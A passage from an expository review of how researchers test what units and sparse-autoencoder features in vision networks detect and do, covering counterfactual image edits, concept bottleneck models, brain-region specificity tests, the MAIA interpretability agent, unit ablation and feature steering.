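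Redrawing or pasting isn't possible for most concepts, so the researchers also tried a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. They gave the model the category and the concept as separate inputs, so the list only had to store everything else. To generate a pair of images, they picked a random list and ran the model on it twice, once with the concept and once without. To edit an existing image, they compressed it and rebuilt it with the concept input switched.

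Since they could also calculate the true effect by redrawing or pasting, they could check both methods. The last column of this table is the plain difference in the classifier's average score between images with and without the concept:

| Concept | Share of each category's images with the concept | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited images | Observed difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
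| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The observed difference was larger than the true effect every time. Generated pairs gave estimates close to the true effect, but edited images gave only about half of it when the bias was strong, possibly because the compressed list, and therefore the edited image, still contained traces of the concept. On photographs of celebrities, the editing method and a different image generator gave similar estimates of the effect of blonde hair, but the true effect there is unknown.

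Goyal and colleagues recommend two checks when the true effect is unknown. One is to change something that must matter, such as the category itself, and confirm that the estimated effect is large. The other is to "change" a made-up concept unrelated to the images, which should have no effect. Their model passed both checks on coloured digits, with effects of 0.152 (out of a possible 0.2) and 0.003. Failing either check is a good reason to distrust an estimate, though one that passes both could still be wrong. For a supposed snout unit, the equivalent checks might be to replace the whole dog and to recolour its collar.

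### Editing photographs

Modern image editors can follow written instructions, such as "turn the green traffic light red", to produce a counterfactual edit, which is a copy of the photograph in which, ideally, only one concept has changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used such edits to test sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in a model that plans a car's path.

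A driving model receives the car's recent motion and intended route along with the camera image. Cars at red lights are usually stopped, so a feature that is active at red lights could be responding to the light or to the lack of movement.

To measure how much the image mattered, the researchers extended the four-version design to more factors. They ran each of 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a moving car. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. Route and motion accounted for the remaining two thirds. The features therefore depend on the image, but a label based only on the images that activate a feature could easily be wrong.

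For the edits, the researchers kept the route and motion fixed and changed only the image. An object detector listed what was in the scene, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) proposed one suitable change from a fixed list, and an image editor made it. They tried 1,000 scenes and obtained 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 95 in which a red light turned green, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. For each feature they then calculated

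response = average of (activation after − activation before) / standard deviation of the feature.

In one example, turning the traffic light red in the image strongly changed a handful of features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. Only the image was changed, so the car's motion can't explain these effects.

Some of the edits went wrong. In one, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. A feature whose activation changed in that picture could be responding to the sign or to the missing cars.

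Making opposite edits to an image helps show whether a feature responds to the concept or to traces left by the editor. A feature for red lights should rise when a light turns red and fall when it turns green, whereas a feature that responds to editing traces would probably move the same way both times. Comparing different edits can also show that a label is too narrow. If a feature rises for red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, "reason to brake" is a better label than "red light".

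The response to an edit only weakly predicted what a feature does in the model. When the researchers raised the features themselves, braking changed in the direction they expected from the edits in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the correlation was 0.17.

### Did the edit change only its target?

Researchers can partly automate the search for bad edits. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, edit images to test whether vision-language models explain their answers consistently. Their subject isn't hidden units, but their check works for any edit:

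1. Outline the target with a segmentation model. For an added object, use the edited image, and otherwise the original.
2. Line up the two images, since editors sometimes shift the whole picture slightly.
3. Count a pixel as changed if its colour, edges or local structure differ by more than a set amount.
4. Accept the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed, and fewer than 30% of those outside.

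If an edit fails, the editor gets one more attempt, which rescues about 20% of the failures. The researchers leave the others out.

These limits are too loose to test whether a unit responds to a snout or to eyes. Suppose the snout covers 5% of a photograph. An edit would pass if it changed one tenth of the snout and 28% of the whole picture elsewhere, which is more than enough to alter both eyes. A stricter test would also outline the eyes and require the edit to leave them unchanged.

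Counting changed pixels also can't show what the new pixels depict. An editor that replaces one snout with another changes plenty of pixels in the right place, so a person or a vision-language model has to confirm that the snout is gone. Even then, discarding failed edits can skew the results, because the remaining photographs are the ones that are easy to edit. For example, frontal portraits may be kept more often than photographs of dogs seen from the side.

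A sham edit would help to measure how much the editing itself affects the unit's activation. The researcher uses the image editor to repaint the snout as a very similar one, and checks that the activation hardly changes. If it falls as much as it does when the snout is removed, the fall after removal is only weak evidence that the unit responds to snouts.

### Concept regions in the brain

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they look for brain regions that represent a concept. A region that responds strongly to pictures of surfing might be responding to water. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test for this, BrainTRACE. An earlier version of the paper, *From Activation to Causality*, called the test BrainCause and described the regions it finds as "causal" rather than "specific".

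The method tests human brains, not artificial networks, and most of the brain responses it uses are a model's predictions. The researchers trained the model on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of people looking at photographs. It predicts how each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, will respond to any new picture.

For each of 260 concepts, the method collects three sets of pictures:

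- Concept images show the concept in many settings. There are 200 for finding a region and 100 more for checking it.
- Distractors show things that often accompany or resemble the concept, but not the concept itself. A language model proposes ten kinds. For human hands, these might include human legs and robot hands.
- Edited images are copies of concept images with the concept removed or replaced. For text, an edit keeps the sign and the background but swaps the words for shapes.

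A vision-language model checks that the concept really is absent from the distractors and the edited images. Each voxel then gets a score:

specificity = ½ [(A − D) + average over concept images x of (r(x) − highest r among the edits of x)].

Here r is the predicted response, A is its average over the concept images, and D is the response to the ten distractor images that activate the voxel most. Using the most activating distractors and edits makes the test strict, but it also lets a single edit that leaves the concept in place ruin a good voxel's score.

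An older method chooses regions by their response to images of the concept. When the researchers tested its regions for one person, 73.4% failed, including the one for "surfing", because the distractors and edits activated them too strongly. Choosing regions by specificity instead, and checking them on separate pictures, reduced the failures to 23% of concepts and raised the successes from 26.6% to 38.7%. This method reported no region for the rest, so about 37% of the regions it did report (23 out of 61.7) still failed.

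The researchers also checked some regions against real scans, and the results supported the comparison with distractors. For the 50 best concepts, the average advantage over distractors was 0.71 for regions chosen by specificity and 0.27 for regions chosen by the older method. But nobody viewed the edited images in a scanner, so the results for edits depend entirely on the prediction model. That model was trained on ordinary photographs, in which surfers are nearly always on water, so it may itself fail to separate surfers from water.

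This limitation doesn't apply to vision networks, because researchers can run an edited image through the network and measure the real activation. Other weaknesses still apply. The remaining false positives were often broad concepts such as "sky" or "reflection", for which the language and image models struggled to produce distractors without the concept. Also, a test can only show that a region or unit is specific compared with the alternatives tested.

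### Units trained to stand for a body part

A concept bottleneck model might predict a bird's species from one unit trained to output whether the beak is curved and another trained to output whether the wing is red. People can inspect and correct these units, but only if the "beak" unit really depends on the beak.

CUB, the standard dataset for concept bottleneck models, does little to make a unit respond to the concept itself. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the usual version assigns the same concepts to every photograph of a species by majority vote. If most photographs of a species show a curved beak, all of them are labelled "curved beak", even those where the beak is hidden. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels agreed with people's annotations of the individual photographs only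 about 82% of the time. A unit can match the labels perfectly by recognising the species from any feature, so training on them introduces the confounder.

Margeloiu and colleagues published early evidence of this in 2021. Their heatmaps for concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour covered the whole bird instead of the wing or the leg, according to Saralajew and colleagues. Heatmaps can be wrong, though, and a few examples don't show how common the problem is.

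Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested it by covering parts of the image with a constant value. Write c(x) for the output of the beak unit on image x. They measure

relevant masking = |c(x with the beak covered) − c(x)|

irrelevant masking = |c(x with some other part covered) − c(x)|,

and average each over concepts. If a curved beak is visible, a good beak unit should have a high value for the first and a value near zero for the second. Raman and colleagues concluded that many concept-based models used in practice depend on parts of the image that shouldn't matter.

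On CUB, masking changed the accuracy of the concept predictions by at most 3.5 percentage points for two popular types of model, whether the mask covered the relevant part or an irrelevant one. Accuracy can miss large changes in the outputs, though. For example, if an output above 0.5 counts as "present", a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the accuracy unchanged. But Saralajew and colleagues also cite a study by Jeon and colleagues that measured the outputs themselves, in models whose concepts need no human labelling. Those outputs kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

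If covering the beak barely changes a beak unit's activation, the unit could be unresponsive to beaks. It could instead respond to any one of several signs of the species, including the beak, just as the snout-or-eyes unit responds to either a snout or eyes. Covering the beak alone can't distinguish these cases, but covering the other parts first and then the beak could. Either way, "beak" is a misleading label, because the unit would still activate if someone edited the image to replace the curved beak with a straight one.

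Saralajew and colleagues changed the network so that each concept score came from one small patch of the image, which could be identified exactly without a heatmap method. This also removed much of the information about species from the scores. A classifier could recover the species from an ordinary network's concept scores 72% of the time, but only 43% of the time when the scores came from small patches. A classifier given people's own annotations of the concepts reached 37.5%. Most of the extra information in the ordinary network's scores had come from elsewhere in the image.

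Small patches didn't make the labels right, however. When the researchers trained the network on the species-wide labels, its units for bodies, wings and tails responded to the head instead. This makes sense because a bird's head often reveals its species, which determines all the labels. Heads and wings appear together in most photographs, so a unit that responds to heads could look like a wing detector in its top images.

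### Agents that design the experiments

Thinking of rival explanations and making pictures to test them is slow when there are thousands of units. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that automates this work using GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. MAIA writes short programs that run experiments on a unit, then uses the results to choose the next experiment. It can retrieve the 15 images that activate the unit most, generate pictures from a description and edit existing ones. For example, it can test a unit on pictures of a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child, or add antelope horns to a picture of a horse.

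Nobody knows the correct label for most real units, so the researchers built 85 artificial ones. Each combines an object detector with a segmentation model, and its activation is the detector's confidence that a chosen concept is present. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. A third type responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. These three types correspond to the toy units for a snout, for a snout or eyes, and for a snout and eyes together.

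Human judges saw the correct label and two descriptions, and picked the description that better matched the label. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, the captioning model, 73% of the time. Human experts also described a quarter of the units, and for those the judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' 53% of the time, so the two were about equally good.

That is encouraging, but a description can beat the alternatives and still be wrong. For the unit that responds only when a leash is present, "dogs" would beat "animals and round objects" even though it leaves out the leash. The artificial units are also limited to simple things that a detector can find, while a real unit may respond to a texture or to several loosely related shapes.

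Another experiment tested more directly whether MAIA can separate a concept from its surroundings. The researchers trained a network on pictures of four dog breeds, with each breed usually shown against the same kind of background. MAIA examined 50 units and selected 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier that used only these 22 was 83.7% accurate on pictures with the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 units chosen at random. Using 22 units that a standard statistical method chose from the same biased data gave 75.7%. The only images MAIA had seen from the biased data were those that activated each unit most strongly, so its advantage probably came from the experiments it ran itself.

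Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs supervision because it tends to confirm its first guess and to draw conclusions from too few pictures. The first problem can arise when an agent sees dogs' faces in a unit's top images, guesses "snout", generates ten pictures of snouts and finds that all of them activate the unit. All ten pictures also contained eyes, and the agent never tried a face without a snout. To reduce this bias, MAIA can use a second copy of GPT-4V, which has no access to the earlier experiments, to describe the images. Requiring the agent to test all four versions of the face before settling on a label would address the problem more directly.

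The image tools also caused failures. The editor often handled "replace the bow tie with a plain shirt" better than "remove the bow tie", and sometimes failed to follow instructions at all. Switching to a better image generator improved MAIA's labels, which suggests that the tools had limited its performance. Ding and colleagues note that newer editors are better at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

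Better models and more freedom to experiment don't guarantee better explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain components of language models. The agent ran about 14 experiments per component, but overall its explanations matched published ones about as well as those the same model gave in a single answer from a fixed set of results.

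Even a good match to published explanations would be weak evidence. Claude had apparently memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but Haklay and colleagues found that this word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. Artificial units with newly invented answers avoid both problems, so they are worth keeping.

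Some recent systems follow a fixed procedure instead. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe what activates neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, generated pictures from each description and used a model to predict the neurons' responses. For 96.1% of the neurons in area V4, the pictures drove predicted responses above the 95th percentile of the neuron's responses to ordinary images. The descriptions therefore capture something that activates the neurons. But the language model never revised its descriptions, and the generated pictures can contain confounders, which BrainTRACE's distractors and edits are meant to rule out.

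Cost limits how many units an agent such as MAIA can test. In *Beyond Top Activations*, running MAIA on 100 units cost $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer, including second attempts for the roughly 10 and 20 units, respectively, that got no description the first time. At those rates, 10,000 SAE features would cost between $6,500 and $11,600. *AnyBottle* (2026), a paper on building concept bottleneck models from only a few concepts, calls MAIA impractical for thousands of SAE features but affordable for a handful. Researchers can use a cheap method to propose labels for all the units, then run the edits and controlled comparisons only on the few whose labels they intend to rely on.

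## What does altering the unit itself show?

Researchers use photographs and edits to test what makes a unit active. To study what its activity does, they change the activation while the network processes an image, then check how the output changes. In unit ablation, they set the activation to zero or another fixed value.

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), one row of W₁ determines when a feature is active, and one column of W₂ is the direction the feature adds to the layer's activations. The row and the column are often similar, but they don't have to be, so raising or lowering a feature along its column tests what the feature does and gives only indirect evidence about what it detects.

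### Overall accuracy and accuracy for each category

If networks rely on specialised detectors, removing a specialised unit should do more damage than removing an unspecialised one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. They measured how specialised each unit was with

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

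where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other categories. A unit that is active for only one category scores 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error increased.

Selective units were no more important than the others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

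Class selectivity isn't the same as detecting a concept, though. A perfect fur detector that was equally active for CIFAR-10's cats, deer, dogs and horses would have a class selectivity of only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't measured selectivity for features, so their result might not apply to units that detect parts or textures.

Averaging over all categories can also hide damage to a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Each category makes up 1/365 of the test photographs, so the 23-point fall for youth hostels lowered overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

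For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. The worst of 365 category results will look bad partly by chance, so the researchers also removed random directions as a control, and the damage was less concentrated. They confirmed that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it predicts damage to the worst-affected category, so the two papers' results are compatible.

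Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed several units at once from another scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts in the training photographs, and then tested the network on different photographs:

| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Naming the scene among 365 |
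| --- | --- | --- |
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| all but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for recognising ski resorts had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". Removing important units lowered accuracy for other categories too. When the researchers removed each category's 20 most important units, accuracy for that category fell to 53.0% on average.

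This is strong evidence for the decision claim, since recognising a ski resort depends on these units, but weaker evidence for the labels. A unit that responded to any white slope would also matter for ski resorts, and the bed unit might respond to pillows. Still, a label can be used to predict which categories will suffer, and Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this. They fitted a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected category from a unit's overlap (IoU) with each labelled concept. On units from two networks that they hadn't used for fitting, the prediction was right 38.7% of the time. Random guessing among 365 categories would be right about 0.3% of the time, so a unit's overlap with concepts does help predict its effect.

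### Removing trees and adding doors

In an image generator, a unit's effect is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues also studied a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns random numbers into pictures of churches. A label such as "tree" describes what one of its units helps to draw. The unit can't detect trees, because it acts before there is a picture.

The researchers chose the 20 units whose activity overlapped most with trees in the finished pictures and set them to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The overlap had shown only that these units tend to be active where trees end up. Removing the units shows that they help produce the trees, though not what any one of them does alone. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must help produce trees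 too.

Raising units gave a more complicated result. When the researchers forced 20 "door" units to high values at chosen places in the picture, doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but hardly ever in the sky or on a tree. The same activations also produced doors of different sizes and styles in different places. As with the toy unit that responds only to a snout and eyes together, the effect depends on what else is present, so a test in a single location could have suggested that these units do nothing.

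### The images on which a unit matters

Ablation was also how Oikarinen and Weng found that the top images of a ResNet-50 unit account for very little of its effect. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they averaged the change in accuracy and the change in loss (which also registers changes in confidence), each as a fraction of the network's total. Write I(x) for the result. The share of a unit's effect that comes from its top images is then

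share = Σ |I(x)| over the top images / Σ |I(x)| over all images.

The share grows slowly with the number of images:

| Top images included | All layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

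If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the effect. The first layer comes close to that. In later layers, each top image matters several times as much as an average one, but the top images are too few to account for most of the total. The 100 images behind a CLIP-Dissect label account for about 1.5% of a unit's total effect.

These figures probably overstate how much the lower activations matter to the network's decisions. The formula ignores the sign of each change, so thousands of tiny shifts in confidence add up even if none changes a prediction. But it would be safe to ignore the lower half of the activations when labelling a unit only if almost all of their effect came from such shifts.

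### Active but not selected

Geng and colleagues approached the decision claim from the other side. Instead of removing units to see whether the prediction changes, they looked for a small set of units that is enough to reproduce it. This works exactly for units that feed the network's last step, where the score for category k is

F_k = b_k + Σ_j W_kj z_j.

Here z_j is the activation of unit j, W_kj is its weight for category k, and b_k is a constant. The procedure adds the units' contributions to the scores of all categories, starting with the unit that contributes most to the predicted category. It stops as soon as that category has the highest score and selects the units added so far.

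Suppose a network with three units and two categories classifies a photograph as a beagle, and the constants are zero:

| Units added | Score for "beagle" | Score for "fox" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| snout | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| snout, ears | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| snout, ears, fur | 6.0 | 4.7 |

The procedure stops after two units, so it selects the snout and ear units and leaves out the fur unit. Ablating the snout unit would change the full scores to 3.0 for "beagle" and 1.5 for "fox", increasing the lead of "beagle" from 1.3 to 1.5. The procedure selects the snout unit because that unit contributes most to "beagle", although it contributes even more to "fox". The procedure can therefore select a unit that isn't needed for the prediction.

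With real networks, the procedure usually selects very few units. The median per photograph was one for ResNet-50, three for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and four and seven for two other networks. More units were active than selected, with medians of two, seven, nine and 15. The gap can be much larger for a single unit. One unit in ViT-B/16 was active in 78.1% of a category's photographs but selected in only 10.0%, and a unit in another network, ConvNeXt, was active in 93.0% but selected in only 9.3%.

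Someone who judged these units only by how often they were active would probably overestimate their importance. But the size of the overestimate depends partly on the threshold for "active", because a single photograph with an unusually low activation can lower that threshold and make the unit count as active in hundreds of others.

### Suppressing and raising SAE features

Researchers can alter an SAE feature without replacing the rest of the layer. Write h for the activations at a patch, z for the feature's activation there, and w for the feature's column of W₂. To change the activation from z to z′, they compute

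h′ = h + (z′ − z)w

and let the network continue from h′. This keeps everything that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error can't be what changes the output.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) suppressed features to test labels they had taken from the images that activated each feature most. In a photograph of a blue jay, they suppressed a feature that seemed to track blue feathers, and the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a related bird without blue plumage. When they suppressed a "sand" feature at every patch of a beach scene, a classifier that labels each patch called the sandy patches "earth, ground" or "water", while the rest of the scene kept its labels.

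The direction of these changes is informative, because a wrong label would often lead to a different prediction. But the bird example would also fit a "crest" feature, since blue jays have a crest and Clark's nutcrackers don't. And if suppressing a feature means setting it to zero, it changes nothing at patches where the feature was already inactive, so the test partly guarantees that the rest of the beach stays the same. The evidence is also mainly individual examples, so it is hard to know how often such predictions fail.

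In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set a feature to a very high value at every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a list of several thousand words. Their score, the sum of the squared changes, is close to 1 if nearly all the probability moves to one word and about 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words.

Raising a "dragon" feature moved most of the probability to "dragon" and a few related words. Such features were a minority. In one layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) scored above 0.10, and about 100 could move all the probability to a single word. The others had little effect or spread the probability over many words, sometimes thousands.

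A feature with no clear effect may still have a correct label. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the feature may not matter to CLIP's output, that it may work only in combination with other features, or that the list may lack the right word. The extreme value could also have pushed the network into a state that no photograph would produce. In the earlier driving experiments, too, a feature's response to an edited image only weakly predicted how raising the feature changed the planned path.

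### Turning an altered feature back into a picture

A changed prediction gives only a rough indication of what a feature detects, because many different properties could turn "blue jay" into another species. RecSAEI, the method that Gu and colleagues presented in November 2026, produces a picture instead. It multiplies a feature's activation by a number γ, using the formula above with z′ = γz. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 4 makes it four times as strong. The method changes only the patches that account for 80% of the feature's activation, with a minimum of four patches. The network's last layer processes the result, and a decoder converts the output into the picture. The decoder is a separate network trained to turn patch activations back into images.

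Altering a unit can separate properties that share a location, such as the colour and pose of a bird's tail. The researchers decided that the feature described earlier tracks white tail feathers because a picture generated from altered activations showed the tail in the same pose but a different colour.

In the test where GPT-5.6-Terra chose between two photographs, Gu and colleagues used four sets of photographs, each with two networks. Adding the pictures to photographs with high and low activations improved the model's accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight cases and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other, which used ImageNet. In that ImageNet case, adding the pictures to the top images alone lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, so the pictures can also mislead the model.

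One reason could be that the decoder, like other image generators, adds things that usually accompany a concept. If a stronger snout came with more prominent eyes, a viewer couldn't tell whether the eyes came from the feature or from the decoder.

As a check, the researchers put the decoded picture back through the original network. If the picture shows what the feature responds to, raising the feature should produce a picture that activates it more, and lowering it should produce one that activates it less. For features of single patches, the activation moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, so the picture is often a poor guide to what activates the feature. The figure was 87.0% for features of the class token, which the method alters indirectly by changing the patch features that influence them.

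Large changes made the mismatch worse. When the researchers pushed patches directly along the gradient of a class-token feature, its activation rose by an average of 342.5 inside the network. When they decoded the picture and ran it through the network again, the activation was 18.5 lower than for an unaltered reconstruction. Pushing by the same amount along the directions of 256 patch features raised activation by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 on the second run.

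A decoded picture is best used as a hypothesis. If it suggests that the feature responds to a white tail, the next step is to test this without the decoder, by editing the tail colour in real photographs and measuring the feature again.

### When the altered state is unnatural

Setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that no photograph produces, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move activations away from their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not.

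Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero. This is probably because many units are at zero for most images, so fixing one at its average adds a signal where there should be none.

A better safeguard is to compare the ablation with an equally large change that is unrelated to what the unit computes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for whole blocks of layers. They replaced a block's output with its average, then repeated the test with the same change shuffled across the block's channels. In the smallest MambaVision network, the accuracy lost to the real and shuffled changes differed by less than 0.05 percentage points on average. In another network, DeiT-Small, the real change lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more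 than the shuffled one, so the damage depended on what the block had computed. Single units may behave differently from blocks, but the same control is easy to run on them. Zhou and colleagues' removal of random directions served a similar purpose.

### When other units make up for the loss

Suppose a network has two units that detect snouts and needs only one of them to recognise a dog. Removing both would stop it from recognising dogs, but someone who tests units one at a time would see no effect and conclude that neither matters.

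Something like this happens in real networks. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type together, accuracy fell 3.7 to 8.4 times as much as the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a similar conflict in the research on class-selective units. One follow-up study's results matched the 2018 result when single units were removed, but showed that selectivity was beneficial when many were removed one after another.

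Training also affects how much a single unit matters. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, removing one unit from the layer with dropout did far less damage to the network's recognition of any category. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation tests a network that learned its weights with the unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

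In language models, researchers have found components that partly restore the output after an ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the ablation exposes a relationship that already existed between the components, rather than activating a backup. The paper's experiments therefore change a signal by graded amounts instead of only removing it. For a supposed snout unit, a similar test would lower the activation in steps, both alone and together with other units that respond to snouts.

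### When the change takes an unused route

Altering a direction, such as an SAE feature, can change the output even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how, and a layer with two neurons is enough to illustrate it. Neuron A is 1 when a snout is present and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. Neuron B affects the output, but it is 0 for every photograph. Now take the direction halfway between them:

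activation = (A + B)/√2.

The direction's value is 0.71 for photographs with a snout and 0 for the rest, so it looks like a perfect snout detector. Suppressing it in a photograph with a snout means subtracting 0.71 times the direction, which changes (A, B) from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The output changes because neuron B is now −0.5. The direction seems to pass the tests for both detecting snouts and affecting the decision, but the network's decisions about real photographs never depended on it.

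Makelov and colleagues found such cases in language models and argued that they should be common, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that other researchers have disputed this. The danger is probably smaller for the SAE features that Stevens and Joseph and their colleagues altered. These features come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, and Makelov and colleagues consider interventions there less prone to the illusion.

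The example also suggests a check, which is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and test whether the rest still distinguishes photographs with a snout from those without. Here only neuron B remains, and it is 0 for both.
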